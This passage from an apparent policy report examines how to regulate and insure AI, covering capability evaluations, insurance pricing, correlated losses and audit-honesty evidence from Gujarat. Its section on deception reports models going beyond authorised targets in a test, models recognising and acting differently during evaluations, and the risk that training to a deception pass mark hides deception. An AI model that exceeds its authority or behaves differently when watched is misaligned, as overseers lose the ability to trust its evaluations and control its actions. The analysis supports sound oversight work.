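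METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, although METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Experiments with people measure danger more directly. In an uplift study, some participants use an AI model while others use only ordinary tools, and researchers compare how well each group does. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February 2027. These studies are hard to repeat because models change, participants get better at using them, and ordinary tools increasingly contain AI. Results from last year's model may also not apply well to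 this year's.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set shared capability thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. If a model gives each actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8.

Perplexity has an exact definition, but companies could compare their results only if they used the same text and accounted for differences in how their models split up words. A company could also lower its figure by training on the test text. It is also doubtful that perplexity measures what a finished product can do. thezvi notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models (models before the further training that turns them into products). Regulators can't tell from that figure what the later training, tools or a better harness would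 add, but it might still help them decide which models need closer testing.

None of these tests has a score at which danger is known to begin. Developers should have to report the results. A high score can justify precautions, but a low one shouldn't count as proof of safety.

### Deception and acting outside authority

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test in which it gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and measured how often they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

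A test with other tasks and settings could rank the two models differently. If a law required only "a test of acting outside authority", a developer could choose one that its newest model passed. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend letting auditors define their own metrics. To interpret a failure rate of 0%, a reader also needs to know the number of runs. Even under ideal conditions, no failures in 50 runs would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

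Test recognition, which made METR less certain about Claude Opus 4.6, can undermine these results too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model. Because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test, the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Declining was sensible, but an auditor with a legal deadline might feel pressure to sign an assessment anyway.

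It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' statements about being in a test have little effect on what they do. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then changed its internal signals so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. An auditor could try this, but only with access to the model's internals.

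*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 publicly downloadable models. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness the researchers measured. Larger models tend to be better at recognising tests, so these results may understate the problem in frontier models.

A pass mark could make deception harder to detect. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was obvious, because this suggested OpenAI would also notice something more serious. If future models misbehaved much less in tests, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A developer under pressure to reach a 1% deception rate might train its model until the visible deception disappeared, and the auditor would not know whether the model had become honest or better at hiding its deception.

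### Estimates of catastrophic risk

No developer could demonstrate a very low risk of catastrophe from experience alone. If a law limited the risk to 0.1% a year, developers would need about 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident of meeting the limit, by the same calculation as for clean tests. Together, the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 500 years to accumulate that record, even if their risks were independent and their models never changed.

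Developers can instead combine expert judgement with evidence about their safeguards, as Anthropic did in its sabotage reports. An auditor can examine that reasoning and reject weak assumptions, but no existing test can show which expert's estimate is right. Assessors under the FRONTIER Act would face the same problem. Requiring a percentage would make the estimate look more precise without making it so, but a law can reasonably require developers to set out their argument and its assumptions for the auditor.

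### Reporting a result without a pass mark

An imperfect test can still be worth requiring if companies only have to report the result. Reading all three of METR's estimates for Sol is more informative than reading none, and the differences between the estimates show why no one should rely on just one. A bad score would not keep a product off the market, so companies would have less reason to train their models for the test. Several years of reports could also give regulators the evidence to justify a pass mark.

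They would still have some reason, since customers and journalists rank companies by whatever numbers they can find. A company could also run a test ten times and publish only the best result. A reporting requirement should therefore make the company or its auditor disclose:

- the exact model version, harness and safeguards;
- the number of attempts and failures, with a range for the true rate;
- every run of the required test, including the bad ones;
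- how the testers treated cheating, and how much the result changes under another reasonable treatment;
- any sign that the model recognised the test;
- known faults in the test itself.

METR's report on Sol and ARC Prize's page on Astra already contain much of this. The auditor and the regulator can receive any details too dangerous to publish.

Disclosure can still mislead if the test measures the wrong thing. A low deception score may reassure people more than it should, even with a page of caveats. Regulators should therefore require auditors to describe what they tried and found, and should not reduce that description to a single score that companies can advertise.

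### What NIST, ISO and the AI institutes have standardised

NIST has published more guidance on AI measurement in 2026 than in any earlier year, but all of it is voluntary and much is still in draft. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge".

| NIST document | What it covers | Status |
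|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Running automated benchmarks and reporting the results | Draft, January 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical methods for benchmark results | Published, February 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | Designing an assessment for one organisation's needs | Draft, August 2026 |
| Key practices | Incidents during training and testing | Published, October 2026 |
| SP 2400-102 | Names for attacks and defences | Draft, November 2026 |
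| SP 2400-801 | Uplift studies | Draft, November 2026 |

These documents mostly cover method, so they can help an auditor run a test properly, but they don't establish what result is good enough. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for example, describes a four-stage process for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. That could suit the refund vendor, but an insurer would struggle to compare two vendors that had designed different assessments.

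NIST has also released an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, an early text meant to speed up the work of standards bodies. NIST still lists some basic questions as open, such as when evaluators should use one AI system to test another.

ISO's standards are strongest on organisations and laboratories. For measurement, ISO and IEC published a technical specification in 2022, ISO/IEC TS 4213, on assessing how well machine-learning models classify things. It is much better suited to narrow tasks, such as sorting customers' emails, than to agents that plan and act for hours.

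The government AI institutes have concentrated on shared tools and joint exercises. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is free software for running evaluations, which makes it easier for two laboratories to repeat the same test. It doesn't specify which test to run or what score a model should reach.

### What to require now

| | Frontier developers | Businesses that deploy AI |
|---|---|---|
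| Require with a pass mark | Named access controls; logs that agents can't alter; deadlines for reporting incidents | The same controls, logs and deadlines; a maximum error rate on a defined task; no success for attacks the vendor claims to have fixed |
| Require to be reported | Dangerous-capability results, with the harness and all runs; attack results by category; what auditors tried and found on deception and acting outside authority | Attack results by category; selection-rate ratios, with an explanation for any below 0.8 |
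| Not yet | A "safe" score on a capability test; a maximum deception rate; a numerical limit on catastrophic risk | A single overall safety score; a promised failure rate under attack |

Most of the pass marks suit businesses that deploy AI, because these businesses can often define the task and count the mistakes. Frontier developers face harder questions, and a law that demanded a pass mark for every one of those questions would push auditors to use numbers they can't defend.

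Regulators could set a pass mark for a capability test once independent laboratories had repeated it with the same harness and got results within each other's stated ranges. They would also need evidence that models scoring above the mark enable more real harm than models scoring below it. They could start collecting that evidence now by requiring test results to be reported.

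## Why test results do not yet give a price for the risk

Even a perfectly reliable test gives an underwriter only part of a price. The laboratory found that the refund vendor's agent resists 96% of attempts to trick it. To turn that figure into an expected loss, the underwriter also has to know how many attempts criminals will make in a year and what each success will cost. With 500 attempts and an average of $150 lost each time, the expected loss is

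500 × 0.04 × $150 = $3,000.

With 50,000 attempts it is $300,000, for the same agent with the same score.

An underwriter needs four quantities, and a test mostly informs one of them.

| Quantity | For the refund vendor | For a frontier developer | What a test contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: how many chances there are for a loss | Refund requests and attacks in a year | Uses of the model, including by people who intend harm | Nothing |
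| Frequency: how often losses occur | Improper refunds in a year | Cases of misuse or loss of control that cause harm | A failure rate under test conditions |
| Severity: how large each loss is | Money paid out before someone notices | Deaths, damage and court awards | Little |
| Correlation: whether losses strike together | Other vendors that rent the same model | Customers and victims whom one fault harms at once | Little, unless testers try one attack on many products |

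The $5 million loss in the earlier premium example could start with one flaw, which the laboratory would record as a single successful attack. A gang could exploit that flaw all weekend. At 500 refunds an hour and $150 a refund, stealing $5 million would take about 67 hours. If staff stopped the payments after an hour, the loss would be $75,000, so the underwriter learns more about severity by testing the vendor's monitoring than by reading the agent's score.

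The earlier premium of $154,000 was based on a 2% chance of that loss each year. An honest underwriter who had read the audit and the test results might only be able to put the chance between 0.2% and 20%. The expected annual loss would then range from $10,000 to $1 million, and the premium from about $15,400 to $1.54 million.

An underwriter who used 2% because it lies in the middle would probably charge too little. If the underwriter thinks the chance is as likely to be between 0.2% and 2% as between 2% and 20%, and spreads it evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 4.3%, because the high values raise the average more than the low values lower it. The premium rises to about $331,000. Careful vendors would refuse to pay that, but vendors with reason to worry might accept. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, firms that had already suffered serious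 AI incidents tended to show more interest in insurance, which hints at this pattern.

Better evidence could lower the premium without making the agent any safer. If an audit convinced the underwriter that the chance was below 5%, the same calculation would give an average of 1.5% and a premium of about $115,000. But the audit would need evidence for the 5% figure, which neither a certificate nor a score on known attacks provides.

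### How many claims an insurer needs

Insurers usually narrow such a range by counting claims. Under classical credibility theory, a set of rules that actuaries have used for about a century, an insurer can rely fully on its own claims once chance is unlikely to distort the count much. If claims arrive independently, the typical random error in a count of *n* claims is about 1/√*n* of the total. An insurer that wants the observed frequency to be within 5% of the truth with 90% probability needs

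*n* = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims,

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations on either side of the average that contains 90% of a normal distribution.

If 2% of vendors have a loss each year, an insurer with 1,000 vendors will take about 54 years to collect the 1,082 claims it needs to estimate claim frequency to within 5%. If it accepts an error of up to 20%, it needs only 68 claims, which takes a little over three years. These counts apply only to frequency. If the standard deviation of loss sizes is three times the average, estimating the total cost of claims to within 5% takes ten times as many claims as estimating their frequency that closely.

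An insurer with fewer claims gives them partial weight. The weight for 30 claims is √(30 ÷ 1,082), or about 17%, and the other 83% goes to whatever the insurer believed beforehand. Suppose it believed in a 2% loss rate and then saw 30 losses among 1,000 vendors in a year, which is 3%. Its new estimate is

0.17 × 3% + 0.83 × 2% ≈ 2.2%.

The premium rises from $154,000 to about $167,000. If the true rate is 3%, the insurer should charge $231,000. Actuaries have more refined methods, but those also depend heavily on the starting estimate when claims are few.

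That dependence may be permanent for AI insurers, because their data goes out of date so quickly. A claim from early 2025 concerns a model that the vendor has probably replaced, along with some of the agent's tools and filters. If an insurer covers 1,000 vendors that together have 20 losses a year, and it discards anything older than 18 months, it will never have more than about 30 usable claims. The weight given to those claims will stay near 17% however long the insurer operates. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an AIUC report on GovAI's website, predicts that traditional actuarial modelling will be difficult for the same reason. AIUC has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells an alternative, but the arithmetic above supports the conclusion.

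Exclusions make the shortage of claims data worse. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 American states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An excluded loss does not become a paid claim, so the insurer may never learn what it cost.

### One fault, a thousand claims

Correlated losses can make AI cover unaffordable even when the insurer has estimated everything else correctly. Suppose 1,000 policyholders each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $3 million. If one shared fault causes all of them, the insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

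European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. The investors who supply this capital want a return, assumed in the table to be 10% a year.

| | Independent losses | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss each year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3.1 million | $99.5 million |
| Loss in a 1-in-200 year | About $19 million | $1 billion |
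| Capital needed beyond the expected loss | $9 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital per policy | $900 | $99,000 |

Each policyholder's expected loss is only $10,000, so with a shared fault the cost of capital is almost ten times the cost of claims.

An insurer would not learn of this risk from past claims. If a shared fault strikes once a century on average, the insurer has a 95% chance of going five years without a claim, and it might then cut its prices. Testing one vendor's agent would also leave the risk unknown, because the test could accurately measure that agent's 1% annual chance of failure but not show whether the other 999 agents would fail on the same day.

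Real portfolios lie somewhere between the two columns, and nobody has good evidence of where. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that a flaw in one widely used model could lead to claims from thousands of unrelated policyholders, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). An insurer can limit its hurricane losses by covering houses in several regions, but a faulty model can cause losses in all of them. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. He distinguishes that from the failure of a shared model, which he calls "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

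Losses can spread even when an insurer divides its policies among vendors that rent from different developers, according to research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, which Rosanes (2026) describes in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) reports a related point from the insurer Allianz Commercial, that many AI systems share models, training data, cloud services and data centres. The mistake at Irregular, which let models from four competing developers onto the internet, is a small example of one failure affecting several developers.

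Losses can also accumulate across kinds of policy. *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by the American research organisation RAND, identifies five ways this could happen. For instance, if a faulty model leaked customers' data and paid out money, the same insurer might face claims on a vendor's liability policy, on a retailer's cyber policy and from directors sued by shareholders. An insurer that counts its AI exposure separately in each department would underestimate the total.

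### Incidents, claims and lawsuits

Without enough claims of their own, insurers can look at public records of AI failures. Allianz reports that the number of incidents on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's list grew from 179 in 2023 to 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. That is a 153% increase in two years, but insurers can't work out how often AI fails without also knowing how often it is used. If businesses used AI five times as much in 2025 as in 2023, the number of incidents per use fell by about half.

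Estimates of the growth rate also vary by source. MIT's figure rose by 72% between 2023 and 2024, while the broker WTW puts the yearly rise from 2022 to 2024 at roughly 50%, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026). Both counts miss incidents that nobody publicises. A chatbot's libel of a company makes the news, but a shop has no reason to disclose that it wrote off $40,000 in improper refunds.

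Verisk's analysts judged that about 77% of the AI incidents reported in 2025 potentially had some insurance impact, according to Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026). This suggests that insurers should pay attention to the databases, but it does not show how many of those incidents led to a payment or how large the payments were.

RAND compared AI incidents with lawsuits, state laws and insurers' filings in the United States, and its results show that relying on any one record can mislead. Misinformation dominated the incidents, while the lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. An underwriter who took frequency from the incidents and severity from the lawsuits would combine two different risks, neither of which resembles fraud against a refund agent. The filings came from the admitted market, where states license insurers and oversee their policy wording. They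 show what those insurers are willing to cover, but not what AI failures cost them, and some specialist AI cover is sold outside that market.

Claims should be better evidence, because an insurer has checked them and paid. Allianz is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, including accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems in vehicles. AI rose from tenth to second in Allianz's 2026 survey of business risks, but claims data so far would not put it among the 20 biggest causes of loss for commercial insurers. Businesses may fear AI more than they should. Allianz's explanation is that insurers often can't identify AI's part in a loss, or record the loss as cyber, crime or product liability. Allianz benefits from the fear because it sells insurance, but the recording problem is plausible.

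Allianz proposes four categories to make the records more useful:

- direct losses, in which the AI system's own output or action does the harm;
- related losses, such as a lawsuit by investors whom a company misled about its AI;
- accelerated losses, in which criminals use AI to commit fraud or cyberattacks;
- dependency losses, in which something else goes wrong but costs more because the company relied on AI and had no fallback.

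A test of the refund agent mainly provides information about the first category. If an insurer grouped all four categories under "AI", it would have more data, but the data would be less useful for pricing any of them.

Lawsuits are easier to find than insurance claims. Gallagher Re, working with MIT and the AI insurer Testudo, counted more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, and filings rose by 137% in the last year of that period. Many of these cases may fail or settle for little, so the count doesn't measure the size of the losses.

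Similar failures can also have very different costs. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot invented for one passenger. Google's search engine invented a lawsuit against Wolf River Electric, a solar company that claims to have lost $25 million in sales in 2024 and is suing Google for more than $110 million. A test for invented facts would count each false statement as one error.

Severity also depends on legal questions that tests cannot answer. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blames a chatbot for her son's suicide. Loughran and Jones explain in *Artificial intelligence on trial* that the court refused to dismiss the case and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a service and therefore outside product liability law. The Hindustan Times reports that Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, may give AI developers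 less protection because their models help create the content. A ruling on product liability or Section 230 could suddenly change a frontier developer's expected losses, even if its models stayed the same.

Businesses that deploy AI face a different legal problem, because AI suppliers' contracts typically cap their liability at 12 months of fees, according to Gallagher Re. If the refund vendor pays a frontier developer $60,000 a year and a fault in the model causes the $5 million loss, the vendor and its insurer could recover at most 1.2% of the loss.

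### Simulations and scenario limits

An insurer can almost set a price from test results if it designs the policy around the test. Munich Re sells performance warranties, which pay when an AI system does worse than promised. Suppose a warranty covers 100,000 of the vendor's refunds and pays $100 for each error beyond the first 1,000. If the true error rate is 0.9%, the agent will make about 900 errors, and the chance of more than 1,000 is below 0.1%. If a bad update raises the rate to 1.5%, the insurer pays for about 500 errors, or $50,000.

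The contract fixes the exposure and the cost of each error, and random sampling measures the error rate. The underwriter still has to estimate the chance of a bad update. If that chance were 10%, the expected loss would be about $5,000, and the insurer could detect a bad update by repeating the tests. Michael von Gablenz, who works on Munich Re's AI insurance, says in Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here* that his team has developed its own pricing method and a way to monitor losses that accumulate. His claim is credible for a warranty of this kind. But the warranty in the example would pay nothing towards a lawsuit, and far too little towards a $5 million fraud.

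For rarer events, insurers often estimate how much they could lose instead of how likely the loss is. CyberCube, a company that sells risk models to insurers, has grouped possible AI catastrophes into six families for this purpose. The insurer picks a scenario, such as a fault in one popular model, and limits its policies so that it would survive the losses. An insurer that could bear a $100 million loss might sell $1 million of cover to each of 100 businesses that rent the model, or $100,000 to each of 1,000 businesses.

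This is prudent, but it gives the insurer a limit without a price. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports an AIUC estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year if the yearly chance of such a catastrophe is 0.01%, and $1 billion if it is 1%. Some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies, and neither side can prove its case without a probability.

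### SaferAI's attempt to connect scores with losses

The non-profit SaferAI has made one of the most detailed attempts to get from a test score to an amount of money. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI. Each estimates the harm that one type of attack causes in a year:

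harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

For example, if 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success per attempt and $1 million in damage per success, the expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by half, the harm would be about five times as large, because 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1.

The chance that an attack succeeds depends on a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and then running malicious software. The researchers ask how likely each step is to work if the one before it has worked. Five steps with an 80% chance each give a 33% chance overall. If AI raises each step to 90%, the overall chance rises to 59%, so modest help at every step can add up.

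The researchers first estimated each factor without AI, from reports on past attacks and expert advice. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve progressively harder tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, they used a computer to draw thousands of combinations from the range of answers, which produced a spread of possible losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the general method.

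Human experts provided the estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each estimated up to 50 values, discussed them with the others, and then estimated them again. For the other scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts, and a human specialist checked for implausible estimates.

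In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of late 2025 increased the expected harm, but the size of the increase is much less certain. In the ransomware scenario, simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies its factors, which widened these gaps, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. One human expert's estimate was a third of the figure for attacks without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure.

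Murray and his co-authors advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and they are right, since a tenfold difference would turn a $154,000 premium into $1.54 million. Their method is still useful for finding where experts disagree. For instance, an insurer could replace the guesses about damage with its own ransomware claims data and focus its research on how many more attackers AI creates.

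Even accurate versions of these models would need more work before an insurer could use them. They estimate harm to all victims of a type of attack, so a ransomware insurer would have to work out its own customers' share. A frontier developer's insurer would have to estimate how much of the harm a court would hold the developer liable for. The method also gives the same estimate for an AI model that can complete all of Cybench's tasks and for any more capable successor. The best AI model at the time had completed 55% of those tasks.

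### What a law can require without a risk metric

An auditor can check whether a frontier developer kept its logs and reported its incidents, but not whether it met a numerical limit on catastrophic risk, because no one has yet connected test results with losses. Until someone does, a mandate can enforce only procedural requirements such as logging and incident reporting.

The same gap makes it hard to set pass marks. Suppose a regulator could raise the mark for resisting fraud from 95% to 99%, which would cost the refund vendor $50,000 a year and cut successful attacks by 80%. If fraud losses fall in proportion, the vendor would save only $8,000 a year if it now loses $10,000 to fraud, but $800,000 if it loses $1 million. A regulator that can't tell which case it faces will tend to choose a round number or whatever most companies already achieve.

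There would be equally little evidence to support a law that made insurers give discounts to audited vendors. The earlier calculation, in which an audit saved the vendor $77,000 a year, assumed that the evidence justified halving the chance of a loss. To test that assumption by comparing audited vendors with others, an insurer would need to track about 2,300 vendors in each group for a year. That would give it an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true annual loss rates of 1% and 2% at the usual significance level. Careful vendors are also more likely to buy audits, so the audited group might have had fewer losses anyway.

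Even the AI insurer Armilla, which has a commercial interest in such discounts, does not claim to have this proof. Writing for Armilla in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*, Wahl (2026) calls lower premiums for independently checked companies "the right long-term model", but accepts that ways of measuring the risk are "still maturing". In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) collects cases from the wider record of insurance in which insurers reduced harm and others in which they failed to. He argues that the result depends on features of the market, such as whether the insured company could afford to pay for the damage it causes.

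An insurer can demand good practice without offering a discount. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that insurers make risk management a condition of full cover instead of excluding AI. The refund vendor's insurer could require it to remove former employees' accounts without knowing exactly how much this reduces the chance of fraud, because the condition is cheap to meet and its purpose is obvious. An expensive condition, such as a yearly audit of the underlying model, would need better evidence.

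A more basic problem with compulsory insurance is that a law can make a developer buy a policy but usually can't make anyone sell one. If a state required far more cover than insurers offer, it would have to ban the developer's models, waive the rule or provide the cover itself. Insurers could refuse simply because they lacked capital, so a ban might have little to do with how dangerous the models were. The developer might also set up its own insurance subsidiary, known as a captive, which could satisfy a loosely written law without any outsider examining the risk.

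Compulsory cover is more realistic for businesses that deploy AI. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends it for certain AI applications, together with strict liability for some harms. A state could start with uses for which insurers already sell cover with adequate limits, and let the insurers set the premium.

### Satellites, nuclear plants and state backstops

Insurers can reply that they have covered new technologies with little data before. In 1965, underwriters at Lloyd's insured Early Bird, the first commercial communications satellite, with almost no comparable launches to learn from. Early satellite insurers had to guess how often failures would occur, much as AI insurers do. A rocket that has failed once in 20 launches could have a true failure rate from about 0.1% to 25%, an even wider range than the refund vendor's.

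But satellite insurers knew nearly everything else. Each launch was one exposure, the policy set the satellite's value in advance, and a failed launch rarely harmed the owners of other satellites, so insurers could survive setting the wrong price. In 1984, booster failures left two satellites, Westar 6 and Palapa B2, in useless orbits. Insurers paid about $180 million, raised their prices and stayed in business.

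This precedent supports insurance for businesses that deploy AI, as long as the policies have modest limits. An insurer that sells 50 policies like the refund vendor's, each with a $2 million limit, can't lose more than $100 million even if all the agents fail together, so it can start with a rough price and improve it. The precedent doesn't help much with frontier developers, because there is no agreed estimate of the worst loss they could cause, and that loss could involve thousands of victims at once.

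Nuclear power looks like a closer match. In 1957 the US government study WASH-740 estimated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Experts' guesses at the yearly chance of a major accident at one reactor ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They disagreed by a factor of 10,000, far more than SaferAI's experts did, but power companies still got insurance that year.

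However, they did not get insurance that would cover the accident the study described. Private insurers pooled their money and offered $60 million per plant, less than 1% of the estimated damage. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government promised another $500 million, and the law capped liability at the combined $560 million. Insurers had priced a small first layer of the risk, while taxpayers and potential victims carried most of the rest without anyone knowing what it was worth.

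Congress later arranged for more money to be available without estimating the probability of an accident. American operators now buy $500 million of private cover for each site, and if an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With more than 90 reactors, this could raise roughly $15 billion. Each operator has a reason to care about the others' safety because it would help pay for their accidents.

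Frontier developers could form a similar pool. AIUC's report on GovAI's website suggests a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as one way to cover catastrophic losses. But the six companies that signed the White House accord would each have to promise $2.5 billion to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, might object to paying as much as OpenAI. To share the cost according to risk, the companies would need the missing risk measurements.

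The same report mentions catastrophe bonds, which pay investors high interest but lose them their money if a named disaster happens. Investors would want an estimate of the disaster's probability before buying, so the bonds could bring in more capital but would still require a risk metric.

Nuclear engineers eventually got better at estimating the chance of an accident. A large government study in 1975 broke possible accidents into chains of failures and multiplied the probabilities, much as SaferAI does. The engineers had a big advantage because other industries had used pumps and valves for decades and recorded how often they failed. AI models have no standard parts with known failure rates, and attackers change their methods when a defence works.

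Even with better estimates, cover for a nuclear disaster can fall far short of the compensation owed. Japan required the operator of the Fukushima plant, where three reactors melted down in 2011, to hold ¥120 billion of financial security. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times that amount, and the operator needed state help to pay it.

A government backstop, in which the state pays losses above a set amount, could let private insurers sell cover they would otherwise refuse. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes a staged backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. If the state paid everything above $50 million in the earlier example of a shared fault, the private insurer's expected loss would fall from $10 million a year to $500,000,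 and the insurer would need far less capital.

The state would take on the other $9.5 million, or 95% of the expected loss. If it charged nothing, insurers would have little financial reason to care whether developers prevented the fault. If it charged a fee based on risk, a public official would have to tell 0.2% from 20%, just as an underwriter would. Trout's earlier proposal to set such fees by surveying experts would produce a number, but SaferAI's results suggest that the number could depend heavily on which experts the official asked.

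A backstop could still help produce the missing data. In 2002, after insurers began excluding terrorism, Congress promised to share large terrorism losses with them and required them to offer the cover. Insurers in that programme must now report their premiums and exposure to the Treasury every year. CSIS also wants NIST to run a database of AI incidents. If a backstop required insurers to report claims to that database, along with the model involved and how often their customers had used it, underwriters could begin to calculate loss rates and see which losses came from the same fault.

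## What earlier audit and insurance requirements achieved

People who want audits required by law assume that those audits will usually be truthful, and people who want insurers to set the terms assume that insurers' conditions reduce losses. AI insurers have too few claims to show whether audits or policy conditions prevent losses, but other industries have relied on both for decades and provide some evidence on these assumptions.

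### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether auditors report truthfully comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, most of them textile factories.

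The researchers randomly chose 240 plants to stay under the usual system, in which each plant picked its auditor and negotiated the fee. The other 233 plants had new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $960), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings, chosen at random.
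- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the usual system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, 73% of auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Some auditors probably took no measurements. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000.

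The new rules cut false passes by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't have come from more honest firms joining the new scheme.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of that difference, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

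Truthful reports probably had this effect because the regulator could punish the worst polluters severely, such as by closing a plant or cutting off its electricity. More frequent inspections alone seem to have achieved less. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results from a separate test of extra government inspections. Inspections rose from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year and led to more citations, but pollution did not fall significantly. A truthful audit of a frontier developer might also change little if the maximum fine is $1 million, as it is for a first violation in Illinois.

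### What the trial implies for California's payment rule

The researchers tested the new rules as a package, so the trial can't show how much each rule contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change.

Gujarat's usual system already required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify it for false reports. AI audit laws rely on similar rules about competence and conflicts of interest, and the Gujarat results are a reason to doubt that such rules are enough.

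Under California's SB 813, a company can still replace a strict IVO, and the threat of losing the contract can matter more than any bonus. Suppose a developer pays an IVO $1 million a year and the IVO normally has an 80% chance of keeping the contract each year. The expected value of the contract is

$1 million ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $5 million,

of which $4 million comes from later years. A harsh report could cost the IVO that $4 million. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about their own package: without random assignment, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor even if a central pool paid the fee.

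The Gujarat rules would suit businesses that deploy AI, because there are many of them and a second auditor can check the same refund records. The insurer in the earlier example repeated 5% of its policyholders' audits. At Gujarat's rate of 20%, the cost of repeat audits would rise from $3,500 to $14,000 per policy, or 18% of a $77,000 premium. If one audit in ten is seriously deficient, the insurer's chance of finding at least one deficient audit in the first year would rise from 41% to 88%.

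Frontier AI developers are a harder case than polluters. With six developers and only a few capable auditors, random assignment would have few possible pairings to choose from, especially after excluding auditors with conflicts of interest. Paying auditors from a central pool would still help, because no developer could stop an auditor's pay. Repeat checks would work for access logs, but not yet for deception, because two competent laboratories could disagree without either being careless, whereas pollution auditors and the engineers who checked them could at least use the same instruments in the same place.

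### Credit ratings before 2008

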